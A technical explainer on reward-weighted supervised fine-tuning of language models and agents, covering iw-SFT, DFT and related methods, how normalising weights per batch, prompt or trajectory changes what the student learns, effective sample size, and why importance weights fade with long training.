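A player can pull one of two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever gives 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A teacher that chooses between them at random averages 0.75. Two thirds of its winning pulls are on the right lever and one third are on the left. A student trained to imitate only the winning pulls copies those proportions and averages 5/6, or about 0.83. It does better than the teacher but still pulls the worse lever a third of the time.

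Now suppose the student was already pulling the right lever 95% of the time before training, and earning 0.975. Training on the filtered data still moves that share towards two thirds. As the loss improves, the guaranteed floor rises from 0.50 to 0.79, but the student's actual reward falls from 0.975 to 0.83. A student that is better than its teacher at some part of a task could get worse at that part in the same way.

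A payout from the left lever is luck, like a pass from the faulty test suite in the previous section. With a reliable test suite, a student that matched the filtered target would never fail. So the lever example applies only when success depends on something the student can't copy, such as a lucky guess that doesn't carry over to the next question, or an approach that the teacher completes half the time but that includes a step too hard for a small student.

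The lower bound on expected reward does not hold for every weighting scheme. Exponential weights give a lower bound on the expected value of exp(R/β) instead. With standardised rewards, some weights are negative, and the inequality reverses for those trajectories. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore prove only an upper bound on the approximation error for SWiFt, their standardised method, and they acknowledge that this bound can be large.

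### Putting the ratio back

Qin and Springenberg's iw-SFT, short for importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning, tightens the bound. They introduce a third distribution q and split the ratio π/μ into (q/μ) × (π/q). Applying the inequality only to the second part gives a new objective:

E_μ[(q/μ) R log π]

If q is close to the student, π/q is close to 1 and the inequality is nearly tight. In practice q is a slightly older copy of the student, which the algorithm refreshes during training. The weight on a successful trajectory is then that copy's probability for it divided by the teacher's.

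This brings back the unstable ratio that linear weighting removed, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth it. Any choice of q gives a valid lower bound, so clipping loosens the bound without making it wrong.

In the two-lever example, the first pass of iw-SFT is ordinary filtering, because the student starts as a copy of the teacher and every ratio is 1. Suppose the student fits the data completely before the algorithm refreshes the weights. It then pulls the right lever two thirds of the time, while the teacher pulled it half the time, so winning pulls on the right get a weight of 4/3 and those on the left get 2/3. The next fit raises the right lever's share to 4/5, the one after that raises it to 8/9, and the student converges to always pulling the right lever.

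Qin and Springenberg describe this as recovering information from the failures that filtering discarded. The information comes from the teacher's probabilities. The right lever has twice as many wins as the left, and the teacher pulled both equally often, so the right lever must win twice as often. Nobody could conclude this from the wins without knowing how often the teacher pulled each lever.

To see what happens when the developer is wrong about the teacher's probabilities, suppose the teacher pulls the left lever 80% of the time. The developer assumes that the teacher chooses at random, and starts the student off choosing at random too. Two thirds of the wins are now on the left, because the teacher pulled that lever so often. The table compares iw-SFT without clipping when the developer knows the teacher's true probabilities and when the developer assumes a random choice.

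| Fit | Right lever, teacher known | Reward | Right lever, teacher assumed random | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (same as filtering) | 1/3 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Second | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1/5 | 0.60 |
| Third | 2/3 | 0.83 | 1/9 | 0.56 |
| Fourth | 4/5 | 0.90 | 1/17 | 0.53 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

With the wrong assumption, iw-SFT converges on the worse lever. It ends up below filtering, at 0.67, and also below the teacher, which earns 0.60. In general the method settles on the action with the highest value of

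(teacher's true frequency × success rate) / assumed frequency

so an action can win because the developer underestimated how often the teacher takes it. Clipping limits the damage but doesn't reverse it. If the ratio must stay between 0.2 and 1.8, the student stops at pulling the left lever 95% of the time.

### iw-SFT on language models

In their main language-model experiment, Qin and Springenberg trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from s1, an earlier project that had selected them from a pool of 59,000 questions for quality and variety. They name Google's Gemini Flash as the teacher, but its weights are not public, so its probabilities for the traces were unknown. They used the student's starting model in its place, after finding that several models of similar size gave the traces similar total log-probabilities.

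On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, iw-SFT scored 66.7%, compared with 56.7% for plain imitation of the same traces. It scored 64.1% against 60.6% on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and 94.8% against 94.4% on MATH-500. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain amounts to three problems, and the standard error of a single score near 57% is about nine points. Qin and Springenberg also took most of the comparison scores from the s1 paper instead of rerunning the models, so small differences in evaluation could account for part of the gap.

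It is also unclear how they limited the ratio. The formula in the paper clips the logarithm of each token's ratio to between 0.2 and 1.8, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds up the results. Taken literally, the formula would give a trace of 5,000 tokens a weight of at least e^100 before training began. The limits would make more sense if they applied to the ratio itself.

Using the starting model in place of the teacher also changes what the weights measure. A trace now gets a large weight if the student has become much more likely to write it since training began. All 1,000 traces had passed the selection, so they all had the same reward. The experiment therefore tests whether it helps to concentrate on the traces that the student is learning fastest. It cannot test whether the method recovers information about failures, because that depends on the teacher's real probabilities.

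Other groups have found both gains and losses. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on long mathematical reasoning traces. iw-SFT scored lower than plain imitation on both AIME 2024 (17.6% against 22.1%) and AIME 2025 (20.3% against 23.0%). These scores are averages over 32 attempts per problem, so they are steadier than scores from a single attempt. Training also made the model worse at following instructions. Its score on the IFEval benchmark fell from 73.9% to 54.4% with plain imitation and to 43.9% with iw-SFT. However, the formula Zhu and colleagues give for iw-SFT weights each token by its own ratio, while Qin and Springenberg's main version uses one weight for the whole trace. In Qin and Springenberg's experiment, a per-token version did somewhat worse than the main one, with 63.3% on AIME 2024 and no gain over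 plain imitation on GPQA Diamond.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also offers a comparison, through a rival method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT). DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the student currently gives that token, and uses no reward. In plain imitation, the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, so for a token with a probability of 1%, the gradient of π is multiplied by 100. Wu and colleagues interpret the factor 1/π as an importance weight that converts an average over the student's distribution into one over the data. DFT cancels this factor, which is the same as maximising the sum of the token probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms. The student then learns little from low-probability tokens, which dominate plain imitation.

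Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and averaged the scores over five benchmarks. They report the gap between DFT and iw-SFT for each model, and the iw-SFT column below is DFT's average minus that gap.

| Model | Before training | Plain imitation | iw-SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
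| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 14.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 39.6 | 37.2 |

On this evidence, iw-SFT beats plain imitation on four of the five models, by large margins on the two Qwen models. DFT makes similar gains on those two without any estimate of the teacher. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from basing the weights on the student's own probabilities, and that the correction towards reinforcement learning may contribute little. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Wu and colleagues trained iw-SFT with the settings from its original paper but for only one epoch.

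Relying on the student's own probabilities works less well when the student needs to learn something new. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, plain imitation raised a model's score from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that DFT reinforces the model's existing predictions. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the model scored 10.7% on AIME 2024 after DFT, slightly below its 11.3% before training, so it seems to have learned almost nothing from the long reasoning traces.

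Zhu and colleagues' own method, proximal supervised fine-tuning, also works without a reward. It compares each token's probability with that of a recent copy of the student, and ignores the token while its probability is more than 28% above the copy's. With the default settings, the model scored 19.4% on AIME 2024, a little below plain imitation, but kept nearly all of its ability to follow instructions, scoring 73.0% on IFEval. None of these reward-free weights distinguishes successful trajectories from failed ones, so if a dataset contains failures, the developer still has to filter them out or weight them by reward.

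### Repeated rounds

A developer can avoid estimating the teacher's probabilities by collecting new trajectories from the student after each round of training. The student from each round is then the teacher for the next, so its probabilities determine how often each kind of trajectory appears in the new data. In the two-lever example, repeated filtering raises the share of the right lever from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. Given the teacher's correct probabilities, iw-SFT simulates such rounds from a single batch of data, and in this example it produces exactly the same shares.

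The proof by Štrupl and colleagues that repeated linear weighting reaches the best policy applies to this procedure. The proof assumes positive rewards, a policy that can take any form, a starting policy that gives every action some probability, and exact expected returns instead of estimates from samples. When the numbers of situations and actions are finite, the gap to the best policy eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. In the two-lever example, the gap to a perfect reward is 0.17 after the first round, then 0.10, 0.06 and 0.03, so it roughly halves each time.

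Progress is much slower when the alternatives are nearly as good. If the left lever gave a reward 99% of the time, each round would multiply the odds of pulling it by 0.99, and halving them would take about 69 rounds. Štrupl and colleagues show that convergence can be slower still with continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies. When they ran the update on a small grid of four rooms, starting from 100 random policies, it converged smoothly to the best route. For neural networks, they expect that one could prove, at most, convergence to a local optimum.

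If each trajectory always earns the same reward and the student matches every target exactly, repeated rounds have the same effect as sharper weights. After k rounds of linear weighting, the target is the original teacher's distribution multiplied by R^k. With exponential weighting, k rounds at temperature β give the same target as one round at β/k, so a developer could in theory run a single round at the lower temperature instead.

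Each real round also produces new samples, an advantage this calculation leaves out. Sharper weights cannot help with the earlier bug that the teacher fixes once in a thousand attempts, because a batch of four is unlikely to contain a fix. But if training on other bugs raises the student's success rate on this one to 1 in 20, four new attempts have a 19% chance of including a fix, which the next round can reinforce. Mu and colleagues collected new conversations once from a partly trained student and report a modest gain over a single round.

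Repeated selection does not need a numerical reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach and colleagues, 2024) studies models that retrain on their own outputs after people have chosen which to keep. Qin and Springenberg describe the paper as interpreting this retraining as a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. On that interpretation, the people choosing outputs supply the reward, whether or not they mean to train the model towards their tastes.

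How close repeated weighting comes to reinforcement learning depends on how much the student changes between the batches it writes. If it takes one small step on each batch, linear weighting is the basic policy gradient method. If it trains to convergence on each batch, the procedure is the reward-weighted regression that Štrupl and colleagues analysed. The single round of imitation in *Marathoner* is at the end of this range furthest from the policy gradient method.

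## What does dividing by the sum of the weights change?

Dividing a weighted loss by the sum of the weights changes only its scale if the sum covers the whole dataset. If the sum covers a batch, a prompt or a single trajectory, the division changes how much the student learns from each trajectory and can cancel the weights.

Write ℓᵢ for −log π(τᵢ | xᵢ), the imitation loss on trajectory i. For a batch of B trajectories, training code can compute either of two quantities:

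mean weighted loss = (1/B) Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ

weighted average = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weighted average is the mean weighted loss divided by the batch's mean weight.

### Over the whole dataset

The sum of the weights over the whole dataset is a constant, so dividing by it doesn't move the minimum of the loss. It multiplies every gradient by the same factor, as if the developer had changed the learning rate. In the four-trajectory example, the mean weight is 0.45 with linear weights and 43 with exponential weights at β = 0.2, so the division roughly doubles the gradients in the first case and makes them 43 times smaller in the second. Adam and AdamW, the usual optimisers for language models, absorb most of this change because they divide each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients.

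The scale still matters if the code clips gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a threshold to that length. With undivided exponential weights, almost every gradient may exceed the threshold, so almost every batch would contribute a gradient of the same length, whatever its weights. The scale also matters if the loss has a second term, such as a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dividing only the weighted part by 43 makes the penalty 43 times stronger relative to it.

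### Over a batch

In practice, the code usually divides by the sum of the weights in the current batch, so only the relative weights within a batch affect the update. A batch with weights 0.1 and 0.1 moves the student as much as the same batch with weights 1 and 1, because each trajectory gets half of the total weight in both cases.

If a batch contains only one trajectory, its weight cancels (wℓ/w = ℓ) and the result is plain imitation. This can happen by accident with agent trajectories, since a single long run may fill a GPU's memory. Developers then process one trajectory at a time and add up the gradients before each update (gradient accumulation). If the code divides by the weight for each trajectory separately, the result is plain imitation even if the nominal batch size is 64. The same thing happens if 64 GPUs each hold one trajectory and divide separately. To avoid this, the code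 has to add up the weights of all 64 trajectories before dividing.

In larger batches, the weights partly cancel. Suppose each batch is a random sample of the teacher's runs in the four-trajectory example, with exponential weights at β = 0.2. Without division, the target has an expected reward of 0.93. With division, the average target has an expected reward of 0.45 for batches of one, 0.64 for two, 0.80 for four and 0.92 for sixteen. The reward is lower for small batches because many of them contain no good run, and division gives their bad runs a full-sized update.

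Statisticians know this as the bias of self-normalised importance sampling. Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, describe the trade-off: dividing by the sum of the weights can make an estimate less scattered, but it introduces bias. *Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025), a paper on quantum computing, gives the leading term:

bias ≈ (1/M) E[w² (F − f)]

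Here M is the number of samples, f is the quantity to average, F is its true average under the target, and w is the weight divided by its mean. With the reward as f, the bias in the example is about −0.17/M. This correctly predicts 0.92 for batches of sixteen. For batches of four it predicts 0.89, well above the true value of 0.80, because the formula relies on the sums staying close to their averages.

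The bias is usually harmless for a single estimate from a large sample. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) notes that, for sample size M, the squared bias shrinks as 1/M² and the variance only as 1/M, so most of the error is random. Training averages over thousands of batches, which reduces the random error, but the bias points the same way in every batch, so more updates don't remove it. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) lists self-normalised importance sampling among its examples of biased gradients. Larger batches reduce the bias, and so does dividing by the mean weight of the whole dataset.

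Dividing by the batch sum does keep the updates at a steady size. In batches of four from the example, the mean weight ranges from 1 to 148, so without the division a few batches would dominate training. Filtering has the same benefit without the bias, because all the successes in a batch have equal weights. A batch with few successes still produces a full-sized update, but from fewer examples.

However, filtering can produce a batch in which every weight is zero. The weighted average is then 0/0, which a computer records as "not a number", and the next update can spread this value to every parameter. If the teacher succeeds a quarter of the time, about one in ten batches of eight trajectories contains no success. Standardised weights sum to zero on every prompt, so their sum cannot be used as the denominator.

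### Which differences survive

Suppose a teacher makes two attempts at an easy bug, scoring 1 and 0.8, and two at a hard bug, scoring 0.2 and 0. The table shows each attempt's share of the training weight under linear weighting, assuming the code skips any case of 0/0.

| Sum taken over | Easy, R = 1 | Easy, R = 0.8 | Hard, R = 0.2 | Hard, R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
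| Random batches of two | 40% | 37% | 23% | 0% |
| Each prompt | 28% | 22% | 50% | 0% |
| Each trajectory | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |

Dividing each weight by the sum for its prompt gives the poor attempt at the hard bug the largest share, because it is the better of the two attempts at that bug. This helps if the developer wants the student to keep training on hard tasks, but hurts if a score of 0.2 means the code is useless.

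#### Per batch

Takubo and D'Amico (2026), in *Intent-aligned Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance via Reasoning Models*, trained a small network to choose the points that a spacecraft passes through while it inspects another. The reward combines fuel use with the quality of the view and is always negative, so they subtracted a minimum reward from each sample's reward before dividing by the batch sum. They do not specify whether this is the minimum of the batch or of the dataset. If it is a batch minimum of −5, a sample that scores −2 counts three times as much as one that scores −4. If it is a dataset minimum of −10, the first sample counts only a third more than the second. With the batch minimum, the worst sample in every batch gets a weight of zero, however good it is, and a batch of samples with equal rewards gives 0/0.

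Robotics researchers often weight short stretches of a demonstration instead of the whole. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold T-shirts, using a model that estimates from video how much of the task is complete. A stretch gets a weight of 0 if it loses progress, 1 if it gains a lot, and something in between otherwise. The loss is a weighted average with a small constant ε added to the sum of the weights in the denominator. When all the weights in a batch are zero, the loss is therefore zero and the batch correctly contributes no gradient.

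Chen and colleagues set the intermediate weights by comparing each gain with a running mean and standard deviation, so the same stretch can get different weights early and late in training. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula but computes the mean and standard deviation once, over the whole dataset. This fixes each stretch's weight before training, but the stretch's share of an update still depends on the rest of the batch.

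*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives each step of robot movement, a thirtieth of a second, a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0 and divides by the total weight. A weight of 0.5 therefore reduces a step's influence only when other steps in the sum have a weight of 1. If every step in the sum has a weight of 0.5, the student learns as much as if every weight were 1. The formula has no ε in the denominator, so an implementer has to handle all-zero batches separately.

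#### Per prompt

In DRIFT, the method for problems with several attempts, Mu and colleagues collect 16 conversations per problem and divide each exponential weight by the mean weight for that problem. Each problem's weights then average 1, so all problems have the same total influence. Without the division, at β = 0.1, a problem that the model always solves at the first attempt would have about 22,000 times the influence of one that it never solves.

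If all 16 conversations have the same return, each gets a weight of 1, so the student imitates them in full even if they all failed. Linear weights would drop such a problem from training. In a group with one immediate success and 15 failures that score 0, each failure has a weight of only 0.0007. The same failure in a group with no successes counts nearly 1,400 times as much.

DRIFT's return also includes a penalty for repeating an answer, so failed conversations can have different returns. One with five different answers has a return of 0, and one that gives the same answer five times has a return of −0.4. The first gets 55 times the weight of the second. The group's weights still average 1, so an unsolved problem keeps its full influence.

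Mu and colleagues report that with 16 conversations per problem, 5.8% of the groups contained only failures. Because all groups have equal total weight, these failures also made up 5.8% of the training weight. Failures made up 26% of all conversations, so the weighting removed most of them but kept the ones from the hardest problems.

In DRIFT, these failures probably do little damage. The student starts as a copy of the model that wrote them, so imitating them mostly leaves it unchanged. Under the exact objective, the student should also stay unchanged when no conversation is better than another. If a separate teacher had written the failures, the student would learn that model's mistakes.

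Small groups make the bias worse. In the earlier example, where the model solves a problem 10% of the time, the exact target almost always succeeds. But a group of four contains a success only 34% of the time, and when it contains none, the model imitates failures at full weight. The average target therefore succeeds 34% of the time with groups of four, 81% with groups of 16 and 99.8% with groups of 64.

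Mu and colleagues also derive a worst-case bound on how many conversations it takes to estimate the mean weight to a fixed precision. The bound grows with exp(2R/β), where R is the highest return. At β = 0.1 and R = 1, this factor is about 485 million, so the bound gives little guidance on whether 16 conversations are enough. In their experiments, training usually went better with larger groups. They attribute this to there being fewer groups in which all conversations succeeded or all failed.

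Du and colleagues also need a mean weight for each prompt, but they estimate it from a batch of different prompts. Their formula averages exp(R/β) over the responses in the batch, multiplying each term by the probability that the original model would give that response to the prompt in question. Taken literally, the formula has the flaw that the reward cancels, as in a batch of one. The model gives almost no probability to a response written for another prompt, so only the prompt's own response contributes much to the average, and its exp(R/β) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its weight.

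#### Within a trajectory

Loupe is an agent that searches the web for facts and images and then writes a plan for a video. Zeng, An and colleagues (2026), in *Loupe*, trained it on about 16,000 trajectories from a stronger teacher. A judge model gives each turn a credit r between 0 and 2. Turn t has nₜ tokens, and the loss for one trajectory is

loss = − Σₜ wₜ Σⱼ log π(aₜⱼ | hₜ) / Σₜ wₜ nₜ, where wₜ = rₜ / Σₛ rₛ

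Here aₜⱼ is the j-th token of turn t, and hₜ is everything that came before the turn. The loss for a batch is the plain average over its trajectories. Dividing each credit by Σₛ rₛ has no effect, because that sum appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the loss.

In one of their examples, a repeated failure to open an archive gets a credit of 0.5, and finding the right page gets 1.6. If the failure took 100 tokens and the successful step took 300, weighting by credit would reduce the failure's share of the trajectory's weight from 25% to 9%.

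The division also cancels the effect of a trajectory's overall quality. If every turn has a credit of 0.5, the trajectory influences the student as much as one in which every turn has a credit of 1.6. Bad trajectories therefore have to be removed beforehand, and Zeng and colleagues filter out those with invalid formats, severe repetition or other gross faults. On their benchmark of 150 video requests, the student trained with the weighted loss scored 64.5 out of 100, and the one trained by plain imitation scored 62.0. Any benefit from the weighting must come from differences between turns in the same trajectory, since the loss ignores differences in overall quality between trajectories.

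### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make a dataset behave like a smaller one. The usual measure is

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

It equals the number of trajectories when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single trajectory has all the weight. In the four-trajectory example:

| Weights | Effective sample size | Expected reward of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 0.45 |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 3.5 | 0.60 |
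| Linear | 2.3 | 0.78 |
| Filtered (0.6 or more) | 2 | 0.80 |
| Exponential, β = 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.93 |

For linear weights, the effective sample size is 1.8² / (0.2² + 0.6² + 1²) = 3.24 / 1.4 = 2.3. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change this result, so neither does dividing them by their sum. A batch of 64 with an effective sample size of 20 gives gradients about as noisy as an evenly weighted batch of 20, so the developer may need a larger batch or a lower learning rate.

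Survey researchers use the same formula when they reweight a sample to match a population. *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for this purpose, notes that the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome. The usual derivation for importance sampling makes a similar assumption, that the squared deviations of the measured quantity are unrelated to the weights (*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, 2025).

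Reward weighting breaks this assumption for anything closely tied to the reward. At β = 0.2, the effective sample size implies that each of the teacher's trajectories is worth a third of a trajectory drawn from the target. For estimating the target's average reward from a large sample, each is worth about 1.6 of them, because the best run has most of the weight and its reward is already close to the target's average. For a trait unrelated to the reward, such as how the agent names its variables, a third is about right. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that ignoring the measured quantity can cause substantial error, but calls the formula a useful general measure when there are many quantities of interest.

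A high effective sample size also does not mean the data are good. Sixteen failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 16, the highest possible for the group, although none of them shows how to solve the problem.

### Long trajectories

Plain imitation usually involves a division too, because training code commonly averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch that the student has to learn. A trajectory with 20,000 such tokens then contributes about twice as much to the loss as one with 10,000, so trajectories do not get equal shares of the update.

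The code can give each trajectory an equal share of the loss by dividing the trajectory's loss by its number of tokens. But this multiplies the trajectory's weight by 1/length, which, as explained earlier, tilts the target towards short runs. Averaging over all the tokens in a large batch divides every trajectory's log-likelihood by the same number, so the target stays close to the teacher's distribution. A developer therefore has to choose between equal shares of the loss and a target that isn't tilted towards short runs.

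With gradient accumulation, a programmer can make this choice by accident. If the code processes one trajectory at a time and averages the loss over its tokens at each accumulation step, it divides each trajectory's loss by that trajectory's length. The same code can train towards a different target on a GPU with more memory, where several trajectories fit into each step.

Kolekar, Genc and colleagues (2026), in *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL*, trained agents to answer questions from Amazon's advertisers. They divide the imitation loss by the number of tokens the agent is trained to predict, so that long trajectories full of tool calls do not dominate the gradient. This works only if the code divides each trajectory's loss by its own token count, because dividing by the batch's total does not change each trajectory's share of the gradient. They also describe the loss as minimising the divergence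 from the teacher's distribution to the student's. If each trajectory's loss is divided by its length, the loss instead minimises the divergence from a version of the teacher's distribution that gives more weight to short trajectories.

Dividing by each run's length can make length outweigh reward. Suppose one run scores 1 and takes 20,000 tokens, while another scores 0.75 and takes 10,000. With linear weights, each token in the lower-scoring run gets 1.5 times the weight of a token in the higher-scoring one. This matters most when hard tasks need long solutions.

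### Checks for an implementer

- Compute the gradient for a single trajectory with a weight of 0.1 and again with a weight of 1. If the two gradients are equal, the weight cancels in batches of one.
- Split the same batch into different numbers of accumulation steps, and across different numbers of GPUs. The total gradient should not change, apart from rounding.
- Run a batch in which every weight is zero. The loss and the gradient should be zero, not "not a number".
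- Add up the training weight that goes to failed trajectories, and list the prompts on which every attempt failed.
- Record the effective sample size of each batch and each prompt, along with the number of successes.
- Compare the average length of the trajectories before and after weighting, including any division by token count.

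## When do the weights make no difference to the trained student?

Even correctly normalised weights can make no difference to the trained student. If each prompt has one trajectory and the student trains until it has memorised them all, every set of positive weights leads to the same minimum of the loss. The weights then affect only how quickly the student learns each trajectory, and so what it has learned if training stops early. They have a lasting effect when trajectories for the same prompt differ, or when something prevents the student from fitting all of them.

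### The memorisation argument

Trajectory i adds −wᵢ log π(τᵢ | xᵢ) to the loss. This term is never negative, and it is zero when the student gives the trajectory a probability of 1. With one trajectory per prompt, a large enough student can bring every term to zero at once, whatever the weights.

Two different trajectories for the same prompt cannot both have a probability of 100%. Suppose an agent's two runs on a bug score 1 and 0.25. With linear weights, the loss is lowest when the student gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. With equal weights, it is lowest at 50% each. More training does not remove this difference.

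However, the weights only matter at the first token where the two runs differ. Suppose the runs are identical for 50 tokens and then open different files. The 80% and 20% are the probabilities of those two choices. After that, each run is the only example with its history, so the student can learn to give every remaining token in both runs a probability of 1. A fully trained student takes the worse branch less often, but when it does, it follows the worse run to the end.

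Similar prompts conflict in the same way if the student is too small to treat them differently. Regularisation, which penalises some changes to the student, also forces a compromise. One example is the penalty KL(π₀‖π) for moving away from the starting model π₀. If the starting model almost never writes a trajectory of weight w, the loss with this penalty is lowest when the student gives that trajectory a probability of w/(w + 1), which is 50% for a weight of 1 and 1% for a weight of 0.01.

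Without such a penalty, the student eventually memorises a trajectory with a weight of 0.01, whereas a weight of 0 removes the trajectory, so the student's behaviour on that prompt depends on what it learned from the others. If trajectories shared no parameters, plain gradient descent would need 100 times as many steps to memorise the trajectory at a weight of 0.01 as at a weight of 1. Over five epochs (passes through the dataset), the trajectory would get the equivalent of a twentieth of an epoch at full weight, which is close to filtering it out, but over 500 epochs it would get the equivalent of five.

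Weights can still save training time when each prompt has only one trajectory. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* multiplies the gradient from each prompt's single reference trajectory by the student's estimated failure rate on that prompt, so that training concentrates on what the student cannot yet do. The estimate is noisy because it comes from a few attempts. If the student succeeds 75% of the time and makes four attempts, noise accounts for 43% of the average squared weight.

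### Experiments on classifiers

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each. They varied the relative weight of the two classes, up to 256 to 1 in either direction, and counted how many test images the network labelled as dogs. Early in training, the network labelled more images as dogs when dogs had more weight. After 1,000 epochs, they found no clear relation between the weights and the count.

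The models also tended to give individual images the same labels. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label. Models that had the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some noise, so the two are not strictly comparable. Still, the weights seem to have mattered no more than the random starting point.

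Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in text. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle. The weights still had an effect at the usual length of training.

The weights still had little effect in the end when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too. L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that L2 regularisation makes the influence of the weights depend on the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty, and they know of no principled way to choose that strength. The weights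 also kept some effect after 1,000 epochs in an image network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

Removing examples did have a lasting effect. Networks trained on fewer images of one class labelled more test images as the other class, and giving the remaining images larger weights did not correct this. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) cites Byrd and Lipton as the reason for filtering actions instead of weighting them exponentially. On medium-quality recordings from three simulated robots, the filter scored 1.9 to 3.2 points higher than exponential weights. The gain may not come from avoiding the fading effect of weights, since the filter also sets its threshold differently.

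### Why the effect fades

The memorisation argument explains why the weights stop mattering on the training data. It does not explain why the networks also agreed on new images, since many settings of the parameters fit the training data perfectly and could differ elsewhere. The usual explanation concerns margins. The margin m of a training example is the score the classifier gives the right label minus the score it gives the wrong one. Once m is large, the weighted loss is approximately

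w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. That is a large change when margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 500. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the parameters and the margins. Almost all the remaining loss then comes from the examples nearest the boundary between the classes, and training moves the boundary as far from them as it can. The boundary's final position depends on the positions of those examples and no longer on their weights.

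Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, a linear classifier reaches the same boundary under any positive weights within fixed limits. The weights still affect how fast training approaches that boundary, and larger weights on the examples nearest to it help. The approach is very slow, because the bound on the remaining distance shrinks as 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the bound can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. If the classes overlap, the weights permanently affect where the boundary lies.

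Xu and colleagues proved a narrower result for neural networks. As a penalty on parameter size shrinks towards zero, the smallest margin, adjusted for parameter size, approaches the same maximum for all such weights. The proof assumes that the network can separate the data and has no bias terms. The result also explains Byrd and Lipton's findings on regularisation, since early stopping and a strong L2 penalty stop the parameters from growing indefinitely, while dropout does not.

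Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment with ratios of up to 128 to 1. The differently weighted networks converged after about 230 epochs. L2 regularisation again restored some of the weights' effect, but only when the training set had equal numbers of cats and dogs. Vo also trained two models to separate points in two interlocking crescents. Logistic regression can only draw a straight line, so it had to misclassify some points, and after 10,000 epochs the weights still determined which ones. A small neural network separated the crescents perfectly, and the weights had no lasting effect.

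Before the weights stop mattering, they can change how quickly a network learns. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two common digits and 10 each of two rare ones. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, but not the rare ones until step 183. When they weighted each digit by the inverse of its frequency, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In a simplified model of this setting, training reaches the same solution with or without weights, but they proved that the time to learn the last distinction falls from √10 (about 3.2) times the time to learn the first without weights to 1.13 times with suitable weights.

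### Does a language model train long enough?

The experiments on how weights lose their effect all used classifiers, with weights that did not come from rewards. The margin argument should partly carry over to language models, because predicting the next token is classification over many thousands of classes. Whether it matters in practice depends on how close fine-tuning comes to memorising the data.

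Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this on long reasoning traces. They trained Olmo3-7B for 51,200 updates in every run, so runs with fewer traces repeated each one more often. The third column shows how often the student's most likely next token matched the training trace, and the last shows its average score on two mathematics competitions and a set of science questions.

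| Epochs | Traces | Training tokens matched | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% |
| 2 | 25,600 | 78.8% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% |

Kopiczko and colleagues report that Olmo 3 was trained by imitation for two epochs and DeepSeek-R1 for two or three, although LIMO, which used a small curated dataset, was trained for 15. After two to four epochs, the student still gets about one training token in five wrong, so the weights should still affect what it learns. Kopiczko and colleagues did not vary the weights, so this is an inference from how far the student is from memorising the training data.

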